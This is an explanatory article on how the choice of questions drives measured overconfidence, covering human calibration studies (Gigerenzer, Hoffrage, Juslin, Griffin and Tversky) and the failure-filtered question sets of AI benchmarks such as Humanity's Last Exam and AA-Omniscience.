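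Average confidence did not vary reliably with the length of the series. If it was roughly the same in every group, forecasts for two answers were nearly right on the cities and about 8 points too high on the quiz, the reverse of the pattern for 50 answers. Asking people for a total instead of a probability therefore does not protect against tricky questions when the total covers only a few questions.

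### Warnings, prizes and a wider scale

Earlier researchers had tried to reduce overconfidence with warnings and rewards, mostly without success. The first experiment included both. Half of the students read that people in most studies had overestimated their knowledge, and were asked to keep this in mind. The researchers also promised half of the students 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group.

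The warning made no detectable difference to confidence at any of the seven levels. The prize increased overconfidence by 3.6 points on average, and the increase came from students who had heard about the prize but not the warning. The instructions did not define the best performance, so these students may have tried to get more answers right. They became more confident without becoming more accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues concede that their theory cannot explain this.

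The confidence scale might also have affected the results. It started at 50%, while forecasts of the total could go down to zero, so a student who suspected a trick question could not state 30%. In the second experiment, about half of the students used a scale from 0% to 100%. They went below 50% for only 0.6% of their answers, excluding one student who did so 67 times. Their overconfidence was 14.4 points on the quiz and 3.7 on the cities, compared with 16.4 and 1.8 for students with the shorter scale. The scale therefore cannot account for the difference between the quiz and the cities. However, the 3.7 points are three times their standard error, so some overconfidence probably remained in that group despite random sampling.

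### City questions matched to the quiz in difficulty

The quiz covered a broad range of general knowledge, while the random set covered only city sizes. To check whether this difference in topic explained the results, Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the share of students who had answered each quiz question correctly, then picked 50 of the city questions with the same shares. Students were about as overconfident on this "matched" subset as on the quiz, and the two calibration curves looked alike. The researchers concluded that both topics produce the same result if the questions are selected.

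But choosing questions by the accuracy of the same students' answers is a form of filtering on failure, which produces overconfidence by itself. Suppose students state 70% confidence on every city question. On half of the questions, 90% of the students are right, and on the other half, 50% are, so their confidence matches their accuracy over the whole set. A researcher who wants 50 questions as hard as the quiz takes 46 from the harder half and 4 from the easier half. Students still state 70% confidence on these questions but get only 53% right, so their overconfidence score is +17.

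Random measurement error can also add a little apparent overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, give an invented example with four cases in which confidence and true accuracy are both 75%. Measurement error makes accuracy appear to be 80% in two cases and 70% in the other two. Anyone who looks only at the cases measured at 70% finds 5 points of overconfidence that do not exist. They warn that matching two question sets of unequal difficulty can introduce this kind of error.

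With 80 students answering each question, the measured accuracy on a typical city question has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true difficulty of the questions varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would explain only about one point of the matched subset's lower accuracy. Most of the drop would come from questions that mislead people, and new students would be overconfident on them too.

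The check rules out the possibility that students are never overconfident about city sizes. The similar curves are some further evidence, since matching the questions' difficulty does not force accuracy to agree at each level of confidence. But the check can't show that selection caused the overconfidence on the quiz, because the same result would be expected if the difficulty of the questions were the cause.

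### Random questions on other subjects

Random samples from other subjects are a better test of whether city sizes are special. Peter Juslin, at Uppsala University in Sweden, developed a similar theory at about the same time. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Juslin drew random questions from several subject areas and found almost no overconfidence overall. His 1994 article traced overconfidence to the informal way experimenters pick almanac questions. According to Juslin and colleagues, that article and the Konstanz experiments both found overconfidence scores close to zero on random sets, with accuracy between 70% and 80%.

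Other random sets have given overconfidence scores a few points above or below zero. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) describes three experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the first, 56 people, mainly students in Konstanz, compared 100 pairs from the 75 largest West German cities and 100 pairs from the 75 largest American ones. Each German pair, such as the 5th and 30th largest cities, had an American pair with the same ranks. Hoffrage expected the American cities to be much harder for Germans and wanted to see whether overconfidence would stay near zero on a hard random set.

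The American cities turned out to be no harder. One of Hoffrage's colleagues later suggested that this was because the students had never heard of many of them. A city whose name they knew was usually larger than one whose name they didn't, so recognizing a name was a useful clue.

For the second experiment, Hoffrage found two tasks that did differ in difficulty. A hundred students in Salzburg compared pairs of people from a list of 286 famous names, judging who was born earlier on some questions and who lived longer on others. It is easy to tell whether Plato or Einstein was born earlier, but not which of them lived longer.

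| Random question set | Mean stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 largest West German cities | 79.5% | 75.7% | +3.8 |
| 75 largest American cities | 72.3% | 76.0% | −3.7 |
| Famous people, earlier birth date | 76.8% | 73.5% | +3.3 |
| Famous people, greater age at death | 62.3% | 57.1% | +5.2 |

The results for famous names support the theory fairly well. Students largely recognised that they knew less on the harder questions. Their accuracy was 16.4 points lower and their confidence was 14.5 points lower, so overconfidence rose by only 1.9 points.

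The results for the two sets of cities support the theory less well. Both sets of questions were random, equally difficult and about the same subject, yet the same people's overconfidence scores differed by 7.5 points. Of the 56 participants, 48 had a higher score for the German cities. Knowing more about the German cities apparently made people more confident without making them more accurate. The theory cannot explain this effect if people's confidence reflects how well their clues work.

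### Changing which cities belong to the class

In Hoffrage's third experiment, 60 students in Salzburg judged random pairs of American cities, but the minimum size of the cities varied. Half the students judged the 75 cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and the other half judged only the 32 with more than 400,000. In each half, ten students received pairs drawn without further restrictions. The ten who judged the set of 75 were 70.7% confident and 72.3% correct, for an overconfidence score of −1.6. The ten who judged the set of 32 were 73.6% confident and 61.5% correct, for a score of +12.1.

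The two groups had only ten students each, but Hoffrage controlled how often the other 40 students could use name recognition, and their results were similar. Their scores were −2.0 and +0.3 on the larger class and +9.4 and +9.9 on the smaller one. So even a good random sample of questions can show almost as much overconfidence as the Konstanz quiz.

This is partly because clues work less well among the largest cities. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, calculated that the city whose name a student recognised was larger than the unrecognised one in 77.4% of pairs from the 75 cities, but in only 69.3% of pairs from the 32. Students did not allow for this and were more confident about the 32, presumably because more of the names were familiar.

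Hoffrage also asked students how reliable they thought such clues were. When a student knew something about one of two cities and had never heard of the other, the known city was larger in 87.5% of pairs from the 75 cities, but the students' average estimate was 70.5%. For the 32 cities, the true figure was lower, at 78.4%, and the average estimate was higher, at 75.6%. These estimates fit poorly with the assumption that people know such frequencies accurately.

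The German cities in the 1991 experiments pose the same problem. The table shows Hoffrage and Hertwig's figures for how often three clues point to the larger city when the minimum population rises from 100,000 to 300,000.

| Clue | 65 cities over 100,000 | 16 cities over 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the top soccer league | 90% | 65% |
| Shorter license plate code | 92% | 65% |
| Intercity train station | 77% | 0% |

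A student who is 90% confident in the soccer clue is well calibrated on the larger class and overconfident by 25 percentage points on the smaller one, at least on the pairs that this clue decides. Hoffrage and Hertwig write that the 1991 experiments were designed without knowledge of this dependence. The cut-off of 100,000 was a salient round number, and a higher one might well have produced overconfidence. Dorst found overconfidence on random pairs of the 20 most populous American cities, which fits this pattern.

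The result also depends on how the researcher pairs the objects. Hoffrage cites a 1998 study by Juslin, Olsson and Winman, who compared unrestricted random pairs with pairs that combined one object from the top half of a ranking with one from the bottom half. The restricted pairs lay further apart in the ranking, and people got more of them right. To judge the result, a reader therefore needs to know which class the objects came from and how they were paired, not just that the questions were "random".

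### Separating selection from subject and difficulty

In the Konstanz experiments, the order of the two sets had no effect on confidence. But the quiz and the city pairs differ in topic, difficulty and how the researchers obtained the questions. Critics later argued that results on the random set looked better only because its questions were easier.

Comparing random and selected sets of similar difficulty gives some idea of how much selection adds to overconfidence. Students got 57.1% right on Hoffrage's random questions about age at death, with 5.2 points of overconfidence, and 56.2% right on the quiz in the second Konstanz experiment, with 15.4 points. The comparison is only rough because the students and topics were different. It also calls for caution because the random set about the 32 largest American cities was easier than either of these and still produced 12.1 points of overconfidence.

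A better test is to compare a hard, unselected set of questions with an easier, selected one. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such a comparison in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, who asked people general-knowledge questions and had them predict the results of upcoming basketball games. In all three response formats, people got more of the knowledge questions right but were more overconfident on them, whereas difficulty alone would have made them more overconfident about the games.

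The questions in that study still differ in subject, and people may be more cautious about games that nobody has played yet than about facts they feel they should know. To keep the subject the same, a quiz writer would have to choose surprising pairs from the same list of cities as the random pairs, before any student had answered them.

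## The dispute over difficulty and the pooled human data

In the first Konstanz experiment, students got 72% of the random city questions right but only 53% of the quiz questions. Researchers had known since the 1970s about the hard-easy effect, in which people taking two-option tests tended to be overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that finding overconfidence only on the quiz "could be entirely due to the difficulty effect", as quoted by Juslin and colleagues.

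If so, a random sample of questions from a hard subject should produce as much overconfidence as an equally hard quiz full of trick questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts little or no overconfidence on the random sample, however hard it is.

### Hard questions drawn at random

Griffin and Tversky tested this with random pairs of American states. People judged which state had the larger population (68% correct), the higher voting rate (51%) or the higher level of education (49%). Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy on all three topics. On voting and education, they did no better than chance. If they had realised this, they would have stated 50% confidence and been well calibrated.

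Tversky (1992) summarises the explanation in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded the research. People pay attention to the strength of evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, but too little attention to its weight, such as how well the writer knows the candidate. They are overconfident when strong evidence carries little weight and underconfident when weak evidence carries a lot. Someone with vivid impressions of two states might feel sure which has the higher voter turnout, even if such impressions are a poor guide to turnout. On this account, the overconfidence comes from how people judge evidence, so random sampling will not remove it.

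An earlier report by Tversky (1990), also called *Decision Under Conflict*, included a draft of the paper. In the draft, Tversky and Griffin accept that tricky questions are likely to produce overconfidence. To avoid the problem, they asked 111 undergraduates about twelve events that would be decided within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. Average confidence was 77% and accuracy was 62%.

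This is a useful test for the same reason as the basketball predictions, but it used only twelve events, and every student judged the same ones. Even if each favoured outcome had a 77% chance, the share that came true would typically differ from 77% by about 12 percentage points through luck. The effect on average accuracy would be smaller where students disagreed, but adding more students would not remove it.

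A comparable group of 60 students predicted their own future answers to an opinion poll with 81% confidence and 87% accuracy. Griffin and Tversky attributed this underconfidence to the greater weight of what people know about themselves. A plain hard-easy effect fits the two results equally well, because they also follow the usual pattern of overconfidence below 75% accuracy and underconfidence above it.

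During the 1990s, other researchers found overconfidence on hard question sets. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, wrote that random sampling had removed overconfidence only when the questions were relatively easy. They called difficulty the major determinant of overconfidence, though not the only one, and agreed that deliberately choosing surprising questions can inflate overconfidence. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative set of questions about geography, politics or baseball. In 1997, Keren wrote that enough studies had found overconfidence "even when items were carefully sampled in a random manner".

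Kahneman and Tversky also disputed what the students' forecasts of their total scores showed. They had proposed years earlier that people judge a single case by its details and a series of cases by their past record. They therefore expected people to be more confident in individual answers than in their total scores, and did not accept the difference as evidence against their approach.

Juslin and colleagues objected that a test with about 50% correct can hardly show anything except overconfidence, because the confidence scale starts at 50%. They wrote that the same method could demonstrate underconfidence with questions that nearly everyone gets right. They wanted evidence of a bias at most levels of accuracy, and reported finding no representative set with more than 75% correct and significant overconfidence. Hoffrage's German cities set comes close, with 75.7% correct and 3.8 points of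 overconfidence.

That standard is fair to theories in which people always favour the answer they have chosen, but less fair to Griffin and Tversky's account, which predicts underconfidence on some easy questions. And someone who states 65% confidence while guessing is overconfident, even if the scale left no room for underconfidence.

### How unbiased judges produce a hard-easy effect

Juslin and colleagues also argued that the hard-easy effect comes partly from how researchers measure it. They described three causes, none of which requires people to favour their own answers.

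The ends of the confidence scale are one cause. Suppose people know exactly how sure they are, but each mark they make on the scale lands 10 points too high or too low, with equal chance. Someone who is certain cannot mark above 100%, so half of their marks stay at 100% and half fall to 90%. They average 95% and look underconfident by 5 points. Someone who is guessing cannot mark below 50%, so they average 55% and look overconfident by 5 points. At 75%, the middle of the scale, the errors cancel. In the extreme case, someone who marks the scale at random averages 75% on every test, so they look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

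Another cause is that accuracy enters both sides of the comparison. The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so any luck that raises accuracy lowers the score by the same amount. In an invented example, a person takes four quizzes of 40 questions, states 75% confidence in every answer and has a 75% chance of getting each one right, so there is no bias and the quizzes are equally hard. The person should get about 15 right in each half of a quiz, but luck adds or removes two, a typical amount for 20 questions.

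| Quiz | Correct, first 20 | Correct, last 20 | Accuracy on all 40 | Overconfidence on all 40 (points) | Overconfidence on last 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17 | 85% | −10 | −10 |
| B | 17 | 13 | 75% | 0 | +10 |
| C | 13 | 17 | 75% | 0 | −10 |
| D | 13 | 13 | 65% | +10 | +10 |

Over all 40 questions, the person looks underconfident on the "easy" quiz A and overconfident on the "hard" quiz D. Purely through luck, the overconfidence score falls by one point for every point that accuracy rises.

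The remedy is to measure a quiz's difficulty with half of its questions and overconfidence with the other half. Based on their first 20 questions, A and B are easy and C and D are hard. On the last 20 questions, the average overconfidence score is zero for both pairs, so the hard-easy effect disappears.

How much this matters depends on the length of the quizzes and how much they really differ in difficulty. For a judge whose mean confidence always equals the true chance of being right, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy is

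$$\text{slope}=-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{luck}}+\sigma^2_{\text{difficulty}}},$$

where the two variances describe how much accuracy varies between quizzes through luck and through real differences in difficulty. The invented quizzes do not differ in difficulty, so the slope is −1. If true accuracy varied around 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope would be about −0.32 for quizzes of 40 questions and −0.02 for quizzes of 1,000.

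Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, generalised the argument. If d is accuracy on a test, f is mean confidence, sd is the standard deviation across tests and corr is the correlation, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\operatorname{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\operatorname{sd}(f)\operatorname{corr}(d,f)-\operatorname{sd}(d)\bigr].$$

A negative result is a hard-easy effect, and the result is always negative when confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does. Judges who are perfectly calibrated on every question nearly always meet this condition. So does a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, giving answers unrelated to the questions. Merkle concludes that finding the effect cannot support any particular theory of confidence.

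The size of the effect can still be informative. Merkle considers only whether the slope is negative and, for simplicity, assumes that tests differ in difficulty only by chance. A steep slope across long tests that really differ in difficulty would need another explanation, whether the test-takers were people or language models.

The third cause is regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. So on subjects where people know unusually little, their confidence tends to be low, but not as low as their accuracy. Measurement error can create this pattern, but so can real differences between subjects, in which case the pattern would reappear with new questions on the same subjects.

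Juslin and colleagues accept that regression of this second kind is more than an artefact. They doubt that it reflects biased thinking, because a habit of looking only for supporting evidence would have to reverse on subjects where people get more than 75% right. The confidence would still mislead anyone relying on the answers, whatever the cause.

### Ninety-five selected sets and 35 random ones

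To compare selection with difficulty, Juslin and colleagues pooled the studies available to them in June 1998 that used two-option general-knowledge questions and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. This gave them 130 results from separate groups of participants. They counted a question set as representative only if the researchers reported defining a natural population, such as all the countries in the world, and sampling from it at random. They counted all other sets as selected, including those whose origin the researchers did not describe.

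| Average across sets | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score (points) | +9 | +1 |
| Size of the score, ignoring its sign (points) | 10 | 3 |
| Share of sets with less than 70% correct | 67% | 34% |

The representative sets' scores were on average only 3 points from zero in either direction, so their small average does not come from large errors cancelling out. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts the equal confidence for people who use the same clues on ordinary and tricky questions, but people who hardly notice how difficult a set is would also be equally confident on both kinds of set. Because the selected sets were harder, these averages cannot separate the two explanations.

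Juslin and colleagues therefore compared the 12 representative sets that had less than 70% correct to the 29 selected sets with the same accuracy to two decimal places. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was 10 points for the selected sets and 5 for the representative ones, each with a 95% margin of 2 points. Random selection was associated with half as much overconfidence at the same difficulty, but some remained.

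These figures imply that mean confidence was about 75% on the hard selected sets and 70% on the equally hard representative ones. If confidence depended only on how many questions people got right, the two would have been equal. The difference makes sense if the selected questions were hard because normally reliable clues pointed to wrong answers.

Matching question sets by accuracy can mislead, as it did when Gigerenzer and colleagues matched city questions to their quiz. Here, any such error would probably make the difference in overconfidence between representative and selected sets look too small. Representative sets averaged 72% correct, so if a set had only 65%, chance was more likely to have lowered its accuracy than raised it, which would increase its overconfidence score. Selected sets averaged 64%, so 65% was typical for them. Juslin and colleagues expect this effect to be very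 modest because each figure summarises a whole study.

Overconfidence rose as accuracy fell in both selected and representative sets. The slope was −0.72 for selected sets and −0.53 for representative ones, so a representative set with 10 points lower accuracy would have about 5 points more overconfidence. At 50% correct, the fitted lines predict 20 points of overconfidence on a selected set and 12 on a representative one. Griffin and Tversky were therefore right that random sampling does not guarantee good calibration on a hard set.

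When the sets were arranged by mean confidence instead of accuracy, neither slope differed reliably from zero. Overconfidence was near zero for representative sets at all levels of confidence, and higher but fairly constant for selected ones. Shared luck distorts this comparison less, because researchers can measure mean confidence more precisely than accuracy. This comparison is also closer to the situation of someone who hears how confident a person is and wants to know how accurate their answers are likely to be.

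The review has other weaknesses as evidence that selection causes overconfidence. The studies were not randomly assigned a type of question set, and they differed in subject matter and participants. Almost half of the representative sets came from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory in Uppsala, although the difference between selected and representative sets appeared among both Swedish and non-Swedish participants.

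The selected group is also a mixture, in which some sets may have been almost random and others full of trick questions. Including nearly random sets would make the two groups look more alike, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. But because the group is mixed, the average of 9 points does not measure the effect of any particular way of choosing questions.

### How much of the slope survives correction

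Juslin and colleagues next estimated how much of the hard-easy effect on representative sets came from the ends of the scale and from shared luck. They used only the 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, which contained almost 40,000 answers.

To correct for the ends of the scale, they fitted a model in which people's private confidence is perfectly calibrated but the number they report includes random error. The model sets any value above 100% to 100% and any below 50% to 50%. The best fit had an error variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. This error alone produced a slope of −0.22, which they removed from the observed slope.

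To correct for shared luck, they split each set of questions in two, measured accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the halves. This gave them 34 data points instead of 17.

| Correction | Slope, with 95% margin | Variation in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Shared luck | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
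| Both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

With both corrections, the predicted overconfidence on a set with 50% correct is 3 percentage points, and the predicted underconfidence on a set with 100% correct is 6. But the margin around the last slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from no hard-easy effect to one three quarters as steep as the original. The true margin is probably wider, since the 34 data points come from only 17 sets.

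Splitting the questions can also hide part of a real effect, because half a quiz is a noisy measure of how hard the whole subject is, and that noise pulls the slope towards zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may build up when one correction is added to another.

In 2008, two groups of researchers debated the correction for the ends of the scale. Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt showed that the error term in such a model can also account for several systematic biases. Juslin's group replied in *The role of random error in confidence judgment* (Olsson, Juslin and Winman, 2008). According to Merkle, the two sides defined "response error" differently, and both discussed how surprisingly large the estimated error was. An error of 14 points is large on a 50-point scale. If part of it comes from people trusting weak evidence too much, the correction removes some of the bias that Griffin and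 Tversky were trying to measure.

Evidence from another group supports the view that difficulty matters less than it seems. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to separate real effects from statistically inevitable ones. They introduced the question-splitting method that Juslin and colleagues later used, and with it they found no significant hard-easy effect across eight subject areas. They found little general overconfidence on two-option questions, but the amount varied systematically by subject area. This agrees with Hoffrage's results for German and American cities.

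Klayman and colleagues found pronounced overconfidence when people gave a range they thought would contain the right number. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the difference in overconfidence between ranges and two-option questions to the way random error affects each format, and a smaller part to people staying too close to their first guess. Whatever the cause, good calibration on randomly sampled two-option questions does not carry over to every other way of expressing confidence.

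The corrections by Juslin and colleagues weaken the use of the hard-easy effect in general-knowledge questions as evidence for the theory of strength and weight. Juslin and colleagues wrote that their corrected results, if right, refute the theory itself, but that goes too far because Griffin and Tversky had also tested it with games of chance. In those tests, strength was the proportion of outcomes in a sample and weight was the size of the sample. People relied too much on extreme proportions from small samples and too little on moderate proportions from large ones, and these results do not depend on the hard-easy effect.

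### Hard questions and misleading questions

Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from the dispute. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* says that traditional calibration curves, which plot accuracy at each level of confidence, have been repeatedly debunked, and cites Merkle among others. But Merkle's derivation covers comparisons between whole tests and expressly excludes calibration curves within a test.

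Koriat accepts that choosing questions representatively greatly reduces or eliminates overconfidence. Sixteen experiments with two-option questions from several subject areas tested whether people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Higher confidence went with right answers on questions that most people got right, but with wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong.

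When Koriat chose questions covering the whole range from those that nobody got right to those that everybody did, confidence followed a U-shaped curve. It was high on questions that nearly everyone got right, lower on those that divided people, and high again on those that nearly everyone got wrong. This pattern fits Gigerenzer and colleagues' distinction between questions that offer only weak clues and questions on which good clues fail.

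This distinction helps to explain why two equally difficult tests can produce different amounts of overconfidence. For example, people may get 65% right on each of two tests. The first has only questions that 65% of people get right. In the second, two thirds of the questions are ones that 90% get right, and the rest are ones that 15% get right. Koriat's curve suggests that people would be more confident on the second test, and so more overconfident, since their accuracy is the same on both.

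## How questions for AI benchmarks are picked, filtered and generated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its makers usually publish a record of where they got the questions and which ones they discarded. Readers can use that record to judge how much of a reported calibration error may come from the choice of questions.

Many recent benchmarks are hard by design. By early 2025, leading models got over 90% of the questions right on MMLU, a broad academic exam that had once been difficult, so it no longer showed clearly which model was better. Benchmark makers responded by filtering on failure, which means throwing out questions that current models could answer.

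### An exam that the models had to fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, HLE, of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

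Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that were too hard for the models. Expert reviewers and the organisers chose the final set from these. Experts wrote the starting pool to be too hard for six particular models and to win a share of $500,000 in prizes, so it does not represent the questions people ask for other reasons.

Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring makes large gaps count for more than they do in expected calibration error. The table shows their 2025 results, with DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini tested on text-only questions.

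| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% | 80 |

The filter almost guaranteed low accuracy for the four models used in it. They scored above zero mainly because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and because the filter allowed for lucky guesses. Their calibration error is therefore close to their average confidence in their wrong answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some questions wrong with high confidence, and this filter would keep those questions.

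Calibration does limit how confident those mistakes can be on average. Suppose a calibrated model gets a share m of a pool right. A share 1 − c of its answers at confidence c are wrong, so its average confidence in its wrong answers is

$$\frac{E[c(1-c)]}{E[1-c]}=\frac{m-E[c^2]}{1-m}\le\frac{m-m^2}{1-m}=m,$$

where E is the average over the whole pool. A calibrated model that gets half of a pool right can thus have an average confidence of at most 50% in its mistakes.

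GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 points, at an accuracy of 3%, implies an average confidence of roughly 80% to 90%. A calibrated model could be this confident only if it had correctly answered about 80% or more of all the questions contributors tried. About 81% of those questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but GPT-4o, the lowest scorer of the four, probably missed many of them. So filtering alone probably does not explain its result, and GPT-4o was probably already overconfident on the unfiltered questions.

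This is a rough argument. The final questions were ones that the other models also missed, and GPT-4o may have been unusually confident about those. Contributors also revised and retried questions, so the 70,000 attempts overlap. The grading instructions set confidence to 100% for any response that gave no confidence figure, which would raise the measured error if many responses omitted it.

By early 2026, scores on the exam had improved. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the exam's text-only questions and found accuracies from 20% for Grok 4.1 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Calibration errors ranged from 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 73 for Grok 4.1.

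Higher accuracy could account for most of this improvement in calibration, even with no drop in confidence. On the text-only questions, calibration error fell 43 points, from 83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 40 for Claude Opus 4.6, while accuracy rose 35 points, from 4% to 39%.

### Factual questions that models may decline

Some benchmarks measure self-knowledge by checking whether a model declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a correct answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Better scoring can remove that incentive, but it doesn't make the questions more representative.

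OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with a single answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, present it as a test of whether models "know what they know" and grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They collected the questions adversarially, looking for ones that GPT-4 would get wrong.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides 1,000 questions filtered and modified from the original set. Its more accurate answers make it a better test of factual knowledge, but its questions still come from a set that OpenAI chose to be hard for GPT-4.

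Another test, FACTS Parametric, began with questions closer to real use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes collecting questions that reflected the interests of many users, requiring that Wikipedia support every answer, and then keeping only the questions that remained challenging for models. The filtered set cannot show how often models are wrong about facts that people want to know, because it leaves out an unknown number of questions that models answer correctly. A random sample of the original collection might have shown this.

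*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6,000-question test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The firm chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages and people working in them increasingly use language models. It had an automated agent write the questions from authoritative publications rather than sampling what those people ask. It then used results from many laboratories' models to make sure the final set was hard enough.

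Models take this test without web search, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

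These figures are easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The table shows the difference for three of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Its last two columns can be calculated from the first two if partially correct answers are few enough to ignore.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
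| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet the answers it gave were wrong slightly more often. It declined many more questions, but it also answered fewer correctly.

The formula for the hallucination rate excludes fully correct answers, so discarding questions that a model gets right doesn't change its rate. This kind of filtering therefore affects the rate less than it affects an overconfidence score. The rate still depends on which questions the model fails to answer correctly. A model may decline a question about an obscure regulation but guess when a question resembles something familiar, so a test with more familiar-looking questions would give a higher rate.

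The rate is also a poor guide to everyday use unless the model's accuracy there is known. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 95% of a user's questions right and guessed on 59% of the rest, it would answer about 3% of the questions wrongly.

### Easy questions that some model got wrong

Selecting questions that models get wrong can produce a test that is easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers collected social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to have "shock value", meaning it would look absurd for such a capable model.

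This filter is much weaker than the one for HLE. If every model had a 5% chance of failing on each try, independently of the others, 64% of questions would pass it. Later models accordingly did well. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and the weakest of the 18 models in the main results, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 68.7% correctly. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the team finished collecting prompts.

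The main measure is reliability, not calibration. Each question is grouped with three close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the groups, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.0%.

The closest thing to a confidence measure is how often models hedged when they failed. Another model, used as a judge, flagged doubts or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge flagged them in 26%, 10% and 6%. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers for hedging, so their results don't show whether hedging helps to identify mistakes. A model that hedged in 39% of its answers, right or wrong, could produce the same figure as one that hedged mainly when it was wrong.

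Kelly and colleagues state that their prompts expose blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. An error rate of 2% on the exam is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra fails at simple tasks in everyday use.

### How filtering collects wrong answer keys

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong, so keeping only the questions a model fails can raise the share of wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions (3%) have wrong keys, and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It misses 97 of the 970 questions with correct keys. It is also marked wrong on the other 30, assuming it never makes the same mistake as the key. If a benchmark maker keeps only the 127 questions marked wrong, 30 of them, or 24%, have wrong keys.

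For a pool with a share e of wrong keys and a model with true accuracy p, the share of wrong keys among its apparent failures is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}.$$

| True accuracy of the model | Wrong keys among its "failures" (3% in the pool) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% |

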